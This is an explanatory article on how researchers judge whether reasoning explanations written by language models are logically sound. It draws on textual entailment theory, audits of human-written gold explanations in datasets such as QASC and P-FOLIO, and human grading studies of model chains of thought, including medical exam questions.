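# Soundness of free-text explanations generated by language models in question answering

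## What makes a generated explanation sound

A language model that answers a question can also give reasons for its answer in its own words, which researchers call a free-text explanation. Such an explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. It may state a false fact or draw a conclusion that does not follow from the facts given. An explanation with neither defect is sound, a term that comes from logic.

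In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) gave a school science question to a system that supports its answers with chains of reasons. The question asked whether a magnet will stick to a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup or a paper plate. The system chose the belt buckle. It explained, roughly, that a belt buckle is metal and metal is sometimes magnetic, so a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic. It added that magnets stick to magnetic metals, so a magnet will stick to a belt buckle. Most readers would accept this explanation, although its first inference is not strictly valid.

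Some of the first models to write such explanations learned from examples written by people. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, took an existing collection of sentence pairs, added human explanations of how the sentences in each pair relate, and trained models to write their own. Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, used no human explanations. One part of their model wrote a few words in response to the question, and the other used those words to choose an answer, so that a person could inspect them.

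The practice spread with chain-of-thought prompting, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced in January 2022. A chain of thought is an explanation written as a sequence of steps, usually before the answer. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, and large models then wrote out steps for new problems. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model set a record for correct answers on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, but this result doesn't show whether the steps were also correct.

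### Valid steps and true premises

A step is one claim together with its premises. A premise is any statement the step relies on, whether from the question, a source text, an earlier step or background knowledge. For example, "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" is the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next. The last claim in the explanation, "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle," is the hypothesis, which restates the question and its proposed answer as a single statement. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) arranges whole explanations as trees, with the hypothesis at the root, known facts at the leaves and intermediate conclusions in between. Terms vary between papers, and Latcinnik and Berant, for instance, use "hypothesis" for the generated explanation itself.

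A step is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. A valid step can still have false premises, because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is sound if and only if it is valid and all of its premises are true. By extension, an explanation with several steps is sound when every step is valid and every starting premise is true. The intermediate conclusions need no separate check, because valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions.

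Tafjord and colleagues collected examples of bad reasoning to train their system on by making an early version of it argue for wrong answers. It argued, for example, that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. If "animals" means all animals, this step is valid, because anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The only fault is the false premise about animals' legs. Other explanations had true premises but an invalid step, or had both faults, so the researchers asked crowdworkers to label the truth of each premise separately from the validity of the step.

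The encyclopedia illustrates true premises with an invalid step by arguing that John Paul II must be a pope because he lives at the Vatican and every pope lives there. During his papacy, both premises and the conclusion were true. The premises do not guarantee the conclusion, however, because they allow people who are not popes to live at the Vatican too. An argument of exactly the same form concludes that the Earth is a basketball because all basketballs are round and the Earth is round.

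Generated explanations also fail in this way, but less visibly. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) discusses a question about which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. A language model supported the right answer, erosion, with three premises: changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape, and the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three premises received the top mark for factual accuracy, but the reasoning step received 2 out of 5 for sufficiency because nothing in it connects erosion with the widening. If "erosion" is replaced with "deposition", another of the answer options, the premises remain true and support that wrong answer just as well.

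A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but many unsound arguments do too. A correct answer therefore does not prove that its explanation is sound, nor does a flaw in the explanation prove the answer wrong.

### Testing for entailment by refutation

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Logicians check this by looking for a counterexample. Let S be the set of premises and C the conclusion. Ansari and Liza (2026) explain in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* that S entails C (in symbols, S ⊨ C) exactly when S together with not-C is unsatisfiable, meaning that no interpretation of the terms makes all of those statements true at once. If entailment failed, some possible situation would make the premises true and C false, and that situation would satisfy S and not-C together.

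If the conclusion in the rabbit case were false, some rabbit would not have six legs. But by one premise that rabbit is an animal, and by the other it therefore has six legs. This is a contradiction, so the premises entail the conclusion. In the Vatican case, supposing that John Paul II is not a pope leads to no contradiction. He could be a gardener who lives on the grounds, and that one possibility is enough to make the step invalid.

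If the premises contradict one another, the test succeeds whatever C is, because adding not-C cannot make them consistent. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give the example of a text according to which Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York. Strictly, that text entails both that El Paso is the capital of Texas and that it is not. A checker therefore has to establish first that the premises can all be true. Otherwise it would approve any conclusion from an explanation that contradicts itself. Ansari and Liza run that check separately and do not count a step as a success when its premises are inconsistent.

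Consistency is a much weaker condition than truth. The rabbit premises are consistent, since one can describe a world of six-legged animals without contradiction. The refutation test also applies to formulas, and Ansari and Liza caution that a proof about formulas does not show that the formulas capture what the English sentences meant.

### Textual entailment

Few everyday explanations would pass the strict test. The belt-buckle explanation fails because its premises, that metal is sometimes magnetic and that belt buckles are metal, could both be true even if every belt buckle were made of brass, which isn't magnetic. Language researchers therefore mostly use a looser relation called textual entailment. In the most widely cited definition, which Korman and colleagues take from Ido Dagan and co-authors, one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the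 second is most probably true. This is closer to inductive validity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes as true premises making the conclusion very likely without guaranteeing it.

Korman and colleagues show that strict and textual entailment can each hold without the other. "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France" because readers know where Paris is, but it does not strictly entail it, because Paris could come to belong to another country. "Most of the passengers survived" textually entails that some died, although it would still be true if everyone had lived. Conversely, the axioms of arithmetic may strictly entail a theorem that takes a hundred steps to prove, but they do not textually entail it, because no ordinary reader could get from the axioms to the theorem.

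They also propose a revised definition, in which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is probable. For example, someone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets may well conclude that he probably lost. But the text does not entail that he lost, since somebody won and it could have been John.

EntailmentBank, Dalvi and colleagues' dataset of explanation trees, follows the textual standard. They trained annotators to write steps whose conclusions "a person would typically infer". Some steps are also strictly valid. For example, if light reflects off reflective objects and a mirror is a reflective object, then light reflects off a mirror. Others are looser. One concludes that an animal's shell is usually hard *for protection* because the shell is usually hard and hard things can serve for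 protection, although neither premise establishes what the shell's hardness is for.

The looser standard gives up the guarantee that made soundness attractive, since true premises and acceptable steps can now lead to a false conclusion. The risk grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 percent. Korman and colleagues point out that in a long proof, each line may textually entail the next even though the first does not textually entail the last. New information can also undo a textual entailment, whereas extra premises never remove a conclusion under strict entailment. For example, "Bill is so responsible" textually entails that Bill is responsible until the reader learns from the preceding sentence that Bill has again forgotten to set his alarm and missed the start of a meeting.

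Whether an explanation counts as sound also depends on the reader. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" may be enough for New Zealanders to conclude that Phil Rudd is from New Zealand, but not for people who have never heard of the town. Weir and colleagues found the same difficulty in practice. People accept explanations that are more or less incomplete, and annotators without careful instructions disagree on where to draw the line between strict deduction and fallible common sense. Weir and colleagues addressed this with a five-point scale that sets detailed conditions for each score. They count a 4 as entailment, and a step can earn a 4 despite minor gaps that would not trouble a lay reader. That threshold is reasonable, but it is a convention, and an explanation that counts as sound under it may not under another.

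### Missing premises

Much of the difference between the strict and the textual standard comes from what writers leave unsaid. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) use the category "missing plausible premise" for arguments that are formally invalid but would become valid if a reasonable premise were added.

Valentino and colleagues discuss a question that asks which of a bean plant's listed traits is not affected by changes in the environment. The correct answer is seed type. The explanation, which people wrote, includes the facts that a plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. The explanation reads well, but when translated into logic it does not entail the answer,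 for two reasons. First, the statement about the environment has to mean that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, since otherwise it might affect inherited ones too. Valentino and colleagues regard this as a fair reading of loose English. Second, the question is about a *change in* the environment, which is logically distinct from the environment itself, so the argument needs a further premise that whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment also affects.

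With that premise added, the refutation is valid. If a change in the environment affected a bean plant's seed type, seed type would be an acquired characteristic. That is impossible, because seed type is inherited and no characteristic is both inherited and acquired.

Almost nobody would object to the added premise, which is why the original explanation seems complete. But the premise has to be reasonable, because any argument becomes valid if one adds "if all of that is true, then the answer is true". The Grand Canyon explanation would become valid with the premise that erosion made the canyon wide, but that premise just restates the answer. The belt-buckle explanation falls in between. It would become valid with the premises that some belt buckles are made of magnetic metal and that anything made of magnetic metal is magnetic. Few readers would dispute either, but the whole question depends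 on the first. Deciding whether an omission is harmless or a real gap therefore requires a judgment about the missing premise, which logic alone does not settle.

### Three faults in one chain

In mathematics, where little depends on common sense, the ways in which a chain can go wrong are easier to separate. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, who propose a method called ARES for scoring steps, use an algebra problem that they adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. The problem gives the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The chain then contains these lines:

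1. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5
2. 5x = 9x − 20
3. x = 5

The 3/5 is an ungrounded claim. The line presents it as given, but the problem has 2/5, and nothing else supports the change. The equation 5x = 9x − 20 comes from an invalid step, since multiplying out the miscopied equation gives 5x = 3(3x − 7), or 5x = 9x − 21. The last line, x = 5, is a propagated error. It follows correctly from 5x = 9x − 20, but that equation is wrong.

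The correct solution starts from 5x = 2(3x − 7), which expands to 5x = 6x − 14 and gives x = 14. Fixing only the multiplication would not have produced this answer, because correct algebra on the miscopied fraction gives x = 21/4.

The same claim can be ungrounded or invalid, depending on whether it is taken from the question or its source text or inferred from earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier's example is the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question or its source text contains the correct year, 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If earlier steps have established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, it is invalid, because those premises lead to 1955. A premise can also be grounded in a source without being true, so an explanation is unsound if the model copies a false date from a document.

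Propagated errors cause the most confusion in practice. The line x = 5 follows from the line before it but is wrong for the original problem, so two careful people can label it differently while agreeing about the algebra. Adding every earlier line to the premises doesn't resolve this. The fraction x/(3x − 7) cannot equal both 2/5 and 3/5, so premises that include both the original equation and the miscopied one are contradictory, and by the strict test they entail every claim, including x = 5 and x = 14. A checker therefore has to decide which earlier claims a step may use.

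You et al. use "sound" somewhat differently from logicians. They divide a chain into base claims, which come with the problem, and derived claims, which the model adds. They assume the base claims are accurate and ask whether each derived claim follows from what precedes it. If a problem included the premise that animals have six legs, a chain concluding that rabbits have six legs would be sound in this sense, even though the conclusion is false. They also note that a claim that doesn't follow may still be true. A story about someone named Sarah putting on running shoes doesn't entail that she lives in Philadelphia, but she may live there.

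### Soundness and faithfulness

Soundness is separate from whether an explanation shows how the model arrived at its answer, which is usually called faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. It suggests testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. In the algebra chain, one could restore the 2/5 and let the model continue. If the model still arrived at x = 5, the written steps would be poor evidence of how it computed the answer.

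A model that really did work from the miscopied fraction would have given a faithful account of a bad calculation. If it had instead remembered x = 14 from its training data and written out a flawless derivation it had not used, its explanation would have been sound but unfaithful. Soundness and faithfulness therefore have to be tested separately, because neither test establishes the other property. Nwadike and colleagues draw the same distinction between faithfulness and what they call "validity", which is close to soundness. An explanation is valid in their sense if its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

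Researchers also use "faithful" inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier find that in work on reasoning it most often means logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, while other authors use it to mean that an explanation accurately describes the model's internal process. In the 2022 Entailer paper, Tafjord and colleagues call a chain faithful when it is valid, meaning that the answer follows from it. They call a chain "truthful" when it reflects what the model believes, and they count a model as believing a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. Neither condition requires the premises to be true. A model that answered yes when asked whether animals have six legs could give the rabbit explanation and meet both conditions.

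## Logical audits of explanations written by people

Human-written explanations serve as the standard for those that models generate. Developers train models on them, as Camburu and colleagues did with e-SNLI. Researchers also score a model's explanation by how closely it matches the human one, called the gold explanation. If the gold explanation is unsound, a model trained on it may learn its faults, and a sound explanation may score lower for differing from it.

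For *P-FOLIO*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,430 human-written proofs for logic problems and used them to train and evaluate models. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on the proofs improved its performance by 10 percent or more on three other logic datasets. To evaluate a model, they sampled several of its proofs and asked GPT-4 whether any took a similar path to the human proof. This test rejects valid proofs that take a different path and can accept proofs that repeat the human author's mistake.

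Scoring an explanation by its match to a gold explanation can mislead even when the gold explanation is good. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, using WorldTree, a collection of school science questions whose explanations combine six facts on average. In one question, the correct answer is that clearing trees from the land will most likely lead to soil erosion. The gold explanation is that plant roots inhibit erosion and that removing an inhibitor causes a process to happen. A model gave different facts, including that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. Automatic scoring gave the model no credit because the two explanations shared no facts.

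On 50 such questions, 36 percent of the best model's explanations were complete according to automatic scoring, and 72 percent according to manual review. Two weaker systems scored 10 and 21 percent in the automatic scoring, but both scored 44 percent in the manual review.

### Three datasets and five classes

In 2021, Valentino and colleagues examined whether the gold explanations are valid arguments, using samples from e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree. In e-SNLI, crowdworkers usually wrote one sentence to explain why one statement follows from another. QASC, which also relied on crowdworkers, is a set of multiple-choice science questions in which each explanation consists of two facts from a fixed collection. WorldTree did not rely on crowdworkers.

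The annotators were researchers in language processing and computational semantics. They rewrote each example as a set of premises and a conclusion. For a multiple-choice question, the conclusion was the question with the correct answer filled in. They then translated the premises and conclusion into first-order logic, which can express claims about "all" and "some" things, and checked whether the premises entailed the conclusion. They did not check whether the premises were true, so the audit measures validity but not soundness.

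Each explanation went into one of five classes:

- Valid and non-redundant. A woman is playing the violin, so a woman is playing an instrument, because a violin is an instrument.
- Valid, but with redundant premises. If four people are bandaging a head wound, then people are bandaging an injured head. The explanation adds only that people are bandaging "an injured head wound".
- Missing plausible premise, as in the bean-plant explanation.
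- Logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" or reversing an implication. One QASC explanation concludes that chordates are vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system. It has the same form as the argument that John Paul II must be a pope because he lives at the Vatican.
- No discernible argument. Another QASC explanation concludes that plants require animals for reproduction, because plants require seed dispersal and animals probably disperse seeds. Wind could do so too, and no obvious premise repairs the argument.

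The table gives the percentage of explanations in each class.

| Class | Average | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 20.42 | 31.37 | 12.24 | 17.65 |
| Valid, but redundant premises | 21.91 | 31.37 | 26.53 | 7.84 |
| All valid explanations | 42.33 | 62.74 | 38.77 | 25.49 |
| Missing plausible premise | 26.00 | 17.65 | 38.78 | 21.57 |
| Logical error | 11.19 | 9.80 | 6.12 | 17.65 |
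| No discernible argument | 20.47 | 9.80 | 16.33 | 35.29 |

On average, fewer than half of the explanations were valid. QASC had the largest share of invalid explanations, at 74.51 percent according to the paper's table, though the text gives 62.74 percent. The two-fact limit probably explains part of this, since an author who noticed a gap could not add a third fact. e-SNLI had the smallest share of invalid explanations, but its inferences are simpler, and half of its valid explanations contain unnecessary premises.

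Valentino and colleagues also looked for explanations that don't distinguish the correct answer from another plausible one, as the Grand Canyon explanation failed to favor erosion over deposition. They found this fault in 26.53 percent of the WorldTree sample and 49.02 percent of the QASC sample. Some QASC questions have more than one plausible answer because a program generated the incorrect answer options.

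Valentino and colleagues drew 100 examples from each dataset, choosing samples whose verbs occurred about as often as in the whole dataset. But the published percentages are probably based on about half that number, because they exactly fit totals of 49 explanations for WorldTree and 51 for each of the others. Each validity rate therefore has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. The difference between QASC and e-SNLI is too large to put down to chance, but chance could explain the difference between QASC and WorldTree.

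The annotators' judgments were also difficult. On the 20 examples per dataset that two annotators both labeled, they chose the same class 72 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements may concern only the kind of fault, such as whether a missing premise is plausible, and would not change the overall rate of invalid explanations.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, later used GPT-4 for the translation, on samples from the same datasets. A theorem prover initially accepted only 36 percent of the explanations from e-SNLI, 12 percent from QASC and 2 percent from WorldTree. However, the low rates were often due to syntax errors in the translations, so they are not a better estimate of how often people make mistakes.

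### The bean-plant example in logical form

The bean-plant question from WorldTree, which the previous section introduced, illustrates how much interpretation goes into one of these labels. It asks which trait is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. For any characteristic w of a bean plant, let

- A(w) mean that w is an acquired characteristic,
- E(w) mean that the environment affects w, and
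- C(w) mean that a change in the environment affects w.

The explanation states that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Taken literally, this is A(w) → E(w), which does not apply to an inherited trait such as seed type. Adding the word "only" reverses the arrow and gives E(w) → A(w). The extra premise about changes in the environment is C(w) → E(w). Together, the two repairs give C(w) → A(w), meaning that a change in the environment affects only acquired characteristics. Seed type is inherited, so such a change does not affect it.

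Valentino and colleagues accept the "only" repair as a charitable reading of an existing sentence, because English generalizations are often vague about the direction of an implication. They count C(w) → E(w) as a missing premise, because no reading of the existing sentences supplies it. They call this premise plausible because it is a general principle of a kind that often appears explicitly in WorldTree.

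The label depends on that charitable reading. The "logical error" class includes explanations that reverse an implication, so a stricter annotator could have put this one there, though it would have been invalid under either label.

### Checking P-FOLIO step by step

P-FOLIO contains explanations written as strict proofs, whereas people writing everyday explanations may never have intended a strict proof. It extends *FOLIO* (2022), a dataset of short stories, each a list of premises, with conclusions to judge as true, false or uncertain. FOLIO also provides a logical formula for each premise and conclusion. Han and colleagues recruited six students with a background in first-order logic to write the proofs. For each step, the students recorded a claim, the one or two premises or earlier steps it rests on, and the inference rule. They also checked one another's work in pairs. Proofs of six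 or more steps took an hour on average.

In October 2026, Ansari and Liza tested whether the steps in these proofs follow from the premises their authors cited. FOLIO has no formulas for the intermediate steps, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini translate the steps into formulas, with instructions to keep any mistakes. They then used the logic solver Z3 to apply the refutation test to each translated step. A derivation passed only if every translated step followed from its cited premises and the derivation established the required conclusion, or its negation if the label was "false".

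Of 386 derivations, 202 (52.3 percent) passed. Of the 1,305 individual steps Z3 tested, 1,075 (82.4 percent) followed from the cited premises. Ansari and Liza then retested the other 230 with all of the story's original premises, and 191 of those followed too.

One of the 191 comes from a two-premise story about Heinrich Schmidt. The first premise is that he was a German politician, and the second is that he was a member of the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The step's author concluded that some German politician belonged to both bodies but cited only the second premise, which does not mention that Schmidt was German or a politician. The conclusion is correct, and the only fault is the incomplete citation.

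The remaining 39 steps did not follow even from the full set of premises. Ansari and Liza examined them by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation and 7 to FOLIO's own formulas.

- In one reasoning error, a premise denies that the Harry Styles song "As It Was" is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The author concluded that it is neither. But denying that two things are both true leaves open that one of them is. The song is from 2022, so the conclusion is true in reality, which may be why the checkers missed the error.
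- In one translation error, a story mentions a program called Wildfeed. FOLIO's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property that some program has, but o3-mini treated it as the name of an individual. The claim that Wildfeed is a program therefore failed, although it follows directly from the text.
- In one annotation error, the text describes Bob as a businessman, but FOLIO's formula calls him only a business person. A correct step about Bob the businessman therefore had no support in the formulas.

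The 21 reasoning errors are 1.6 percent of the tested steps. The true rate could be higher. The claims in the 191 recovered steps follow from the story, but their authors may have reached some of them by a bad inference. Another 209 steps were not tested, mostly because o3-mini produced no usable translation or the author cited an earlier step that is missing from the dataset. Ansari and Liza warn against reading 52.3 percent as a measure of how well people reason.

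To see whether steps could pass because of a bad translation, they compared 50 randomly chosen passing steps with their formulas. They judged 46 of the translations faithful. Three made a stronger claim than the original sentence, and one changed its meaning. This suggests that few steps passed because of a bad translation, but they didn't measure how often a bad translation makes a good step fail.

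### Errors in FOLIO's formulas

Ansari and Liza would have found far more than seven annotation errors if they had used the whole dataset. Of the 871 derivations they started with, 763 had a definite label and formulas that a program could read, but in 354 of these the formulas for the premises did not support the label. In 75 cases, for example, the conclusion used a predicate that appeared nowhere in the premises. Ansari and Liza excluded all 354, so their results describe the part of P-FOLIO with the better formulas.

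Researchers already knew about such errors. FOLIO's creators found inconsistencies in early versions of the formulas and added a round of quality control. Researchers evaluating *LINC* (2023), a system that combines language models with logic provers, discarded 22 of 204 examples, including eight whose formulas did not produce the given label.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the formulas in the same part of FOLIO by hand and found many more errors. Of 275 entries, 117 (42.5 percent) had incorrect formulas. Twenty-nine of these had syntactic errors such as mismatched parentheses or misspelled symbols. In one story about a club member named Bonnie, a formula contains the name "bonne", which a solver treats as a different person. The other 88 were well formed but did not mean what the English sentences meant. Brunello and colleagues also corrected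 17 labels and marked 49 entries as ambiguous, often because "either ... or" can be read as allowing both options or only one.

The 42.5 percent figure is calculated per entry, and an entry can be a whole story. Of the 275 entries, 202 are single-sentence conclusions and 73 are stories of about six sentences each. A story counts as incorrect if any sentence has an incorrect formula. Brunello and colleagues estimate that about 82 percent of individual sentences have correct formulas, assuming one error per faulty entry. However, the story is the more relevant unit for checking entailment, because one wrong premise can change which conclusions follow.

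These errors also affected models' measured accuracy. When Brunello and colleagues asked three models to translate FOLIO's sentences into logic, accuracy was 11 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected data. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for instance, rose from 50.9 to 74.2 percent. The models also received a corrected list of symbols to use, so part of the gain may come from clearer instructions rather than fairer scoring.

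### Faulty explanations or the wrong standard?

These audits could mean that many gold explanations are defective, or that strict validity is the wrong standard for explanations that people find complete. The five classes allow an estimate of how much the results depend on the standard. Also accepting explanations that lack only a plausible premise raises the share that passes from 39 to 78 percent for WorldTree, from 63 to 80 percent for e-SNLI, and from 25 to 47 percent for QASC.

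For WorldTree, the second reading is therefore quite convincing. Jansen and colleagues had science teachers rate the facts in its gold explanations, and the teachers considered 98.5 percent relevant. Relevant facts can still leave a gap, but people routinely leave out what they expect a reader to know. Jansen and colleagues quote Joanna Korman and Sangeet Khemlani, who hold that all explanations are incomplete and that people just find some more complete than others. Strict validity is also a poor measure of how informative an explanation is. The bean-plant explanation is informative but fails the test, while the one about the head wound passes even though it only repeats what the reader already knows.

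Even by the more lenient standard, more than half of the explanations in QASC contain a logical error or no discernible argument. The 21 reasoning errors in P-FOLIO also still count as errors, because its authors set out to write strict proofs. The citation gaps are harder to classify, because a reader who has the whole story can easily fill them in, but a program that checks each step against its cited premises will reject any step with a gap.

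Reviewers who apply the ordinary standards of their subject, without translating anything into logic, also find faulty reference explanations. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models, and their human-written solutions. Among the questions that failed the first screening, more solutions were invalid than valid. In mathematics, 59.6 percent of these questions had a correct answer but 65.9 percent had an invalid solution, so at least a quarter had a correct answer with an invalid solution. Missing steps were more common than outright contradictions. These rates apply only to questions that failed the first screening, and the share of invalid solutions in the whole exam would be lower.

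Faulty solutions do not affect scores on Humanity's Last Exam, because the standard evaluation uses only the question and the final answer. They matter more where researchers compare a model's reasoning with the human solution, as Han and colleagues did, because a mismatch is evidence against the model only once someone has checked the human solution. The effect on training is less clear, because Ansari and Liza did not measure whether models learn the faults they found. Han and colleagues' model improved on other datasets after training on P-FOLIO's proofs, despite the errors in them.

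## People grading the explanations that models write

Human-written explanations have faults too, so comparing a model's explanation with one can be misleading. Graders can instead judge the model's steps directly. This is slow and often needs specialists, so many such studies cover only a few dozen answers.

### Separate labels for facts and logic

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected human labels for 1,002 chains of thought containing 3,360 steps, released as the REVEAL dataset. They built it mainly to test automatic verifiers, but the labels also describe the chains themselves. The chains came from Google's Flan-PaLM-540B and Flan-UL2-20B and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, all models from 2022 and 2023. Later models are much stronger, so the results are a historical baseline.

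The questions came from four datasets. Some need a yes-or-no answer that depends on unstated background knowledge, some require combining two facts from Wikipedia, and some are about sports. Others ask for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

Annotators recorded up to four things about each step:

1. Relevance: whether the step helps to answer the question. An irrelevant step does not count against the chain.
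2. Type: whether the step states a fact that needs an outside source, draws an inference from earlier steps, or does both.
3. Attribution, for factual steps: whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supports the step, partly supports it, contradicts it or does none of these. A search program supplied up to three paragraphs, and annotators stopped at the first one that fully supported or contradicted the step.
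4. Logic, for inferences: whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps. A step that comes after a faulty inference gets no logic label, which keeps propagated errors out of the count.

Jacovi and colleagues made facts and logic separate tasks because they call for different kinds of attention. An annotator checking a fact reads one paragraph closely and ignores the rest of the chain, while an annotator checking an inference has to consider the whole chain and notice what is missing. Doing both at once is harder, and one can interfere with the other. Separating the tasks also allowed different people to do them, and those judging logic assumed every outside fact was true.

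In one example, a chain gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is far too high, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so the logic label for the concluding step is "correct". The error appears only in the attribution label for the first step.

Each chain received five sets of labels per task, from a pool of 13 annotators. The retrieved text fully supported 43.8 percent of the factual steps, while 87.5 percent of the logical steps were correct. Of the 1,002 chains, 77.3 percent had at least one step without full support, 18.5 percent had a logical error, and only 200 had neither fault. These totals imply that about 27 chains had only a logical error, so most chains with a logical error also had a step without full support.

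Annotators found that none of the retrieved paragraphs supported the claim in 38.6 percent of factual steps, but an unsupported claim can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of these steps, ten from each source dataset, and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true ones, the paragraphs were on topic but the reader also needed some common knowledge, such as that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant text. Of the last two, one combined two claims, only one of which had support, and the other referred to the basketball player Jaylen Brown only as "Brown".

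Treating every "unsupported" step as false would therefore overstate the number of false steps among them by about a factor of two. If the 40 steps are typical, about 18 percent of all factual steps were unsupported and false, not counting those that the retrieved text contradicted. The estimation questions also lower the support rate, because their creators designed them to need facts that are hard to look up.

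### Scoring how well premises support a conclusion

REVEAL's logic label is a yes or no, with no score for the size of a gap. Weir and colleagues used their five-point scale to label a dataset called RDTE. They took its criteria from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language:

- Relevance is the difference a premise's truth makes to the conclusion. That birds have wings is more relevant to whether they can fly than that the Earth has oxygen, although birds do need oxygen.
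- Acceptability is whether a reader should accept the premise. In practice, the annotators scored whether it was factually correct.
- Sufficiency is whether the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion.

Weir and colleagues added a score for redundancy, because a premise can be relevant but repeat what another premise provides. More than 30 conditions tie the sufficiency score to the others. For example, a step can score at most 4 for sufficiency if any premise scores 3 or less for factuality, relevance or redundancy.

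The annotators gave the premises of the Grand Canyon explanation these scores, where 5 is best and a 5 for redundancy means that the premise is not redundant:

| Premise | Factuality | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The Grand Canyon is a landscape | 5 | 3 | 5 |

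The missing link between erosion and the widening would by itself have given a sufficiency score of 3. The third premise lowers the score to 2 because the argument is hardly weaker without it. The score therefore measures more than validity, but the pass mark of 4 limits the effect, because an otherwise perfect step can still pass with one redundant premise.

Four of the paper's authors scored about 1,000 steps written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and only 27 percent passed. In 49 percent of the steps, at least one premise scored 3 or less for relevance. They scored factuality only for the 267 steps from school science questions, since the others depended on obscure facts such as actors' birth years. Of those 267 steps, 28 percent had at least one false premise.

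These rates describe candidate steps for a search program that tries many ways of supporting a statement and discards the bad ones, not the explanations that a user would receive from GPT-4. Weir and colleagues also deliberately included attempts to support wrong answers. One question asks which acclaimed director made several mob movies with the actor Frank Vincent, with options including Martin Scorsese and Ralph De Vito. To support De Vito, a model generated the premises that Vincent appeared in several mob movies and that De Vito directed several. The step got a 3 because the premises do not state that these were the same movies.

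None of the science steps that argued for a wrong answer passed, as one would expect when the premises have to be true. The pass rate for right answers in science must therefore be higher than the overall science rate, but Weir and colleagues do not report it separately.

### Right answers with flawed reasons in medicine

To find out how often right answers come with flawed reasoning, graders have to look at right answers separately from wrong ones. Medical exams are convenient for this because they have official answers, often with explanations, and physicians can judge the reasoning.

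In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each working in their own specialty, graded the three parts with access to the official explanation.

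GPT-4V answered 81.6 percent of the questions correctly, about as many as the physicians did without reference material (77.8 percent). But the explanations for 35.5 percent of its right answers had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2 percent of right answers, the reasoning in 12.4 percent and the recalled knowledge in 8.9 percent. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several signs but did not recognize that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason for ruling out a condition that shares one of the patient's symptoms.

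The results for GPT-5 look much better. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) gave it 203 questions from a 2024 exam for American orthopaedic surgery trainees, and it answered 159 correctly. A reviewer compared the reasoning for 44 of those correct answers, chosen at random, with the official explanations. The reviewer gave full marks to 42, found that one agreed only in part, and judged the reasoning for the other absent or irrelevant. This is a flaw rate of 4.5 percent, though with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 15 percent.

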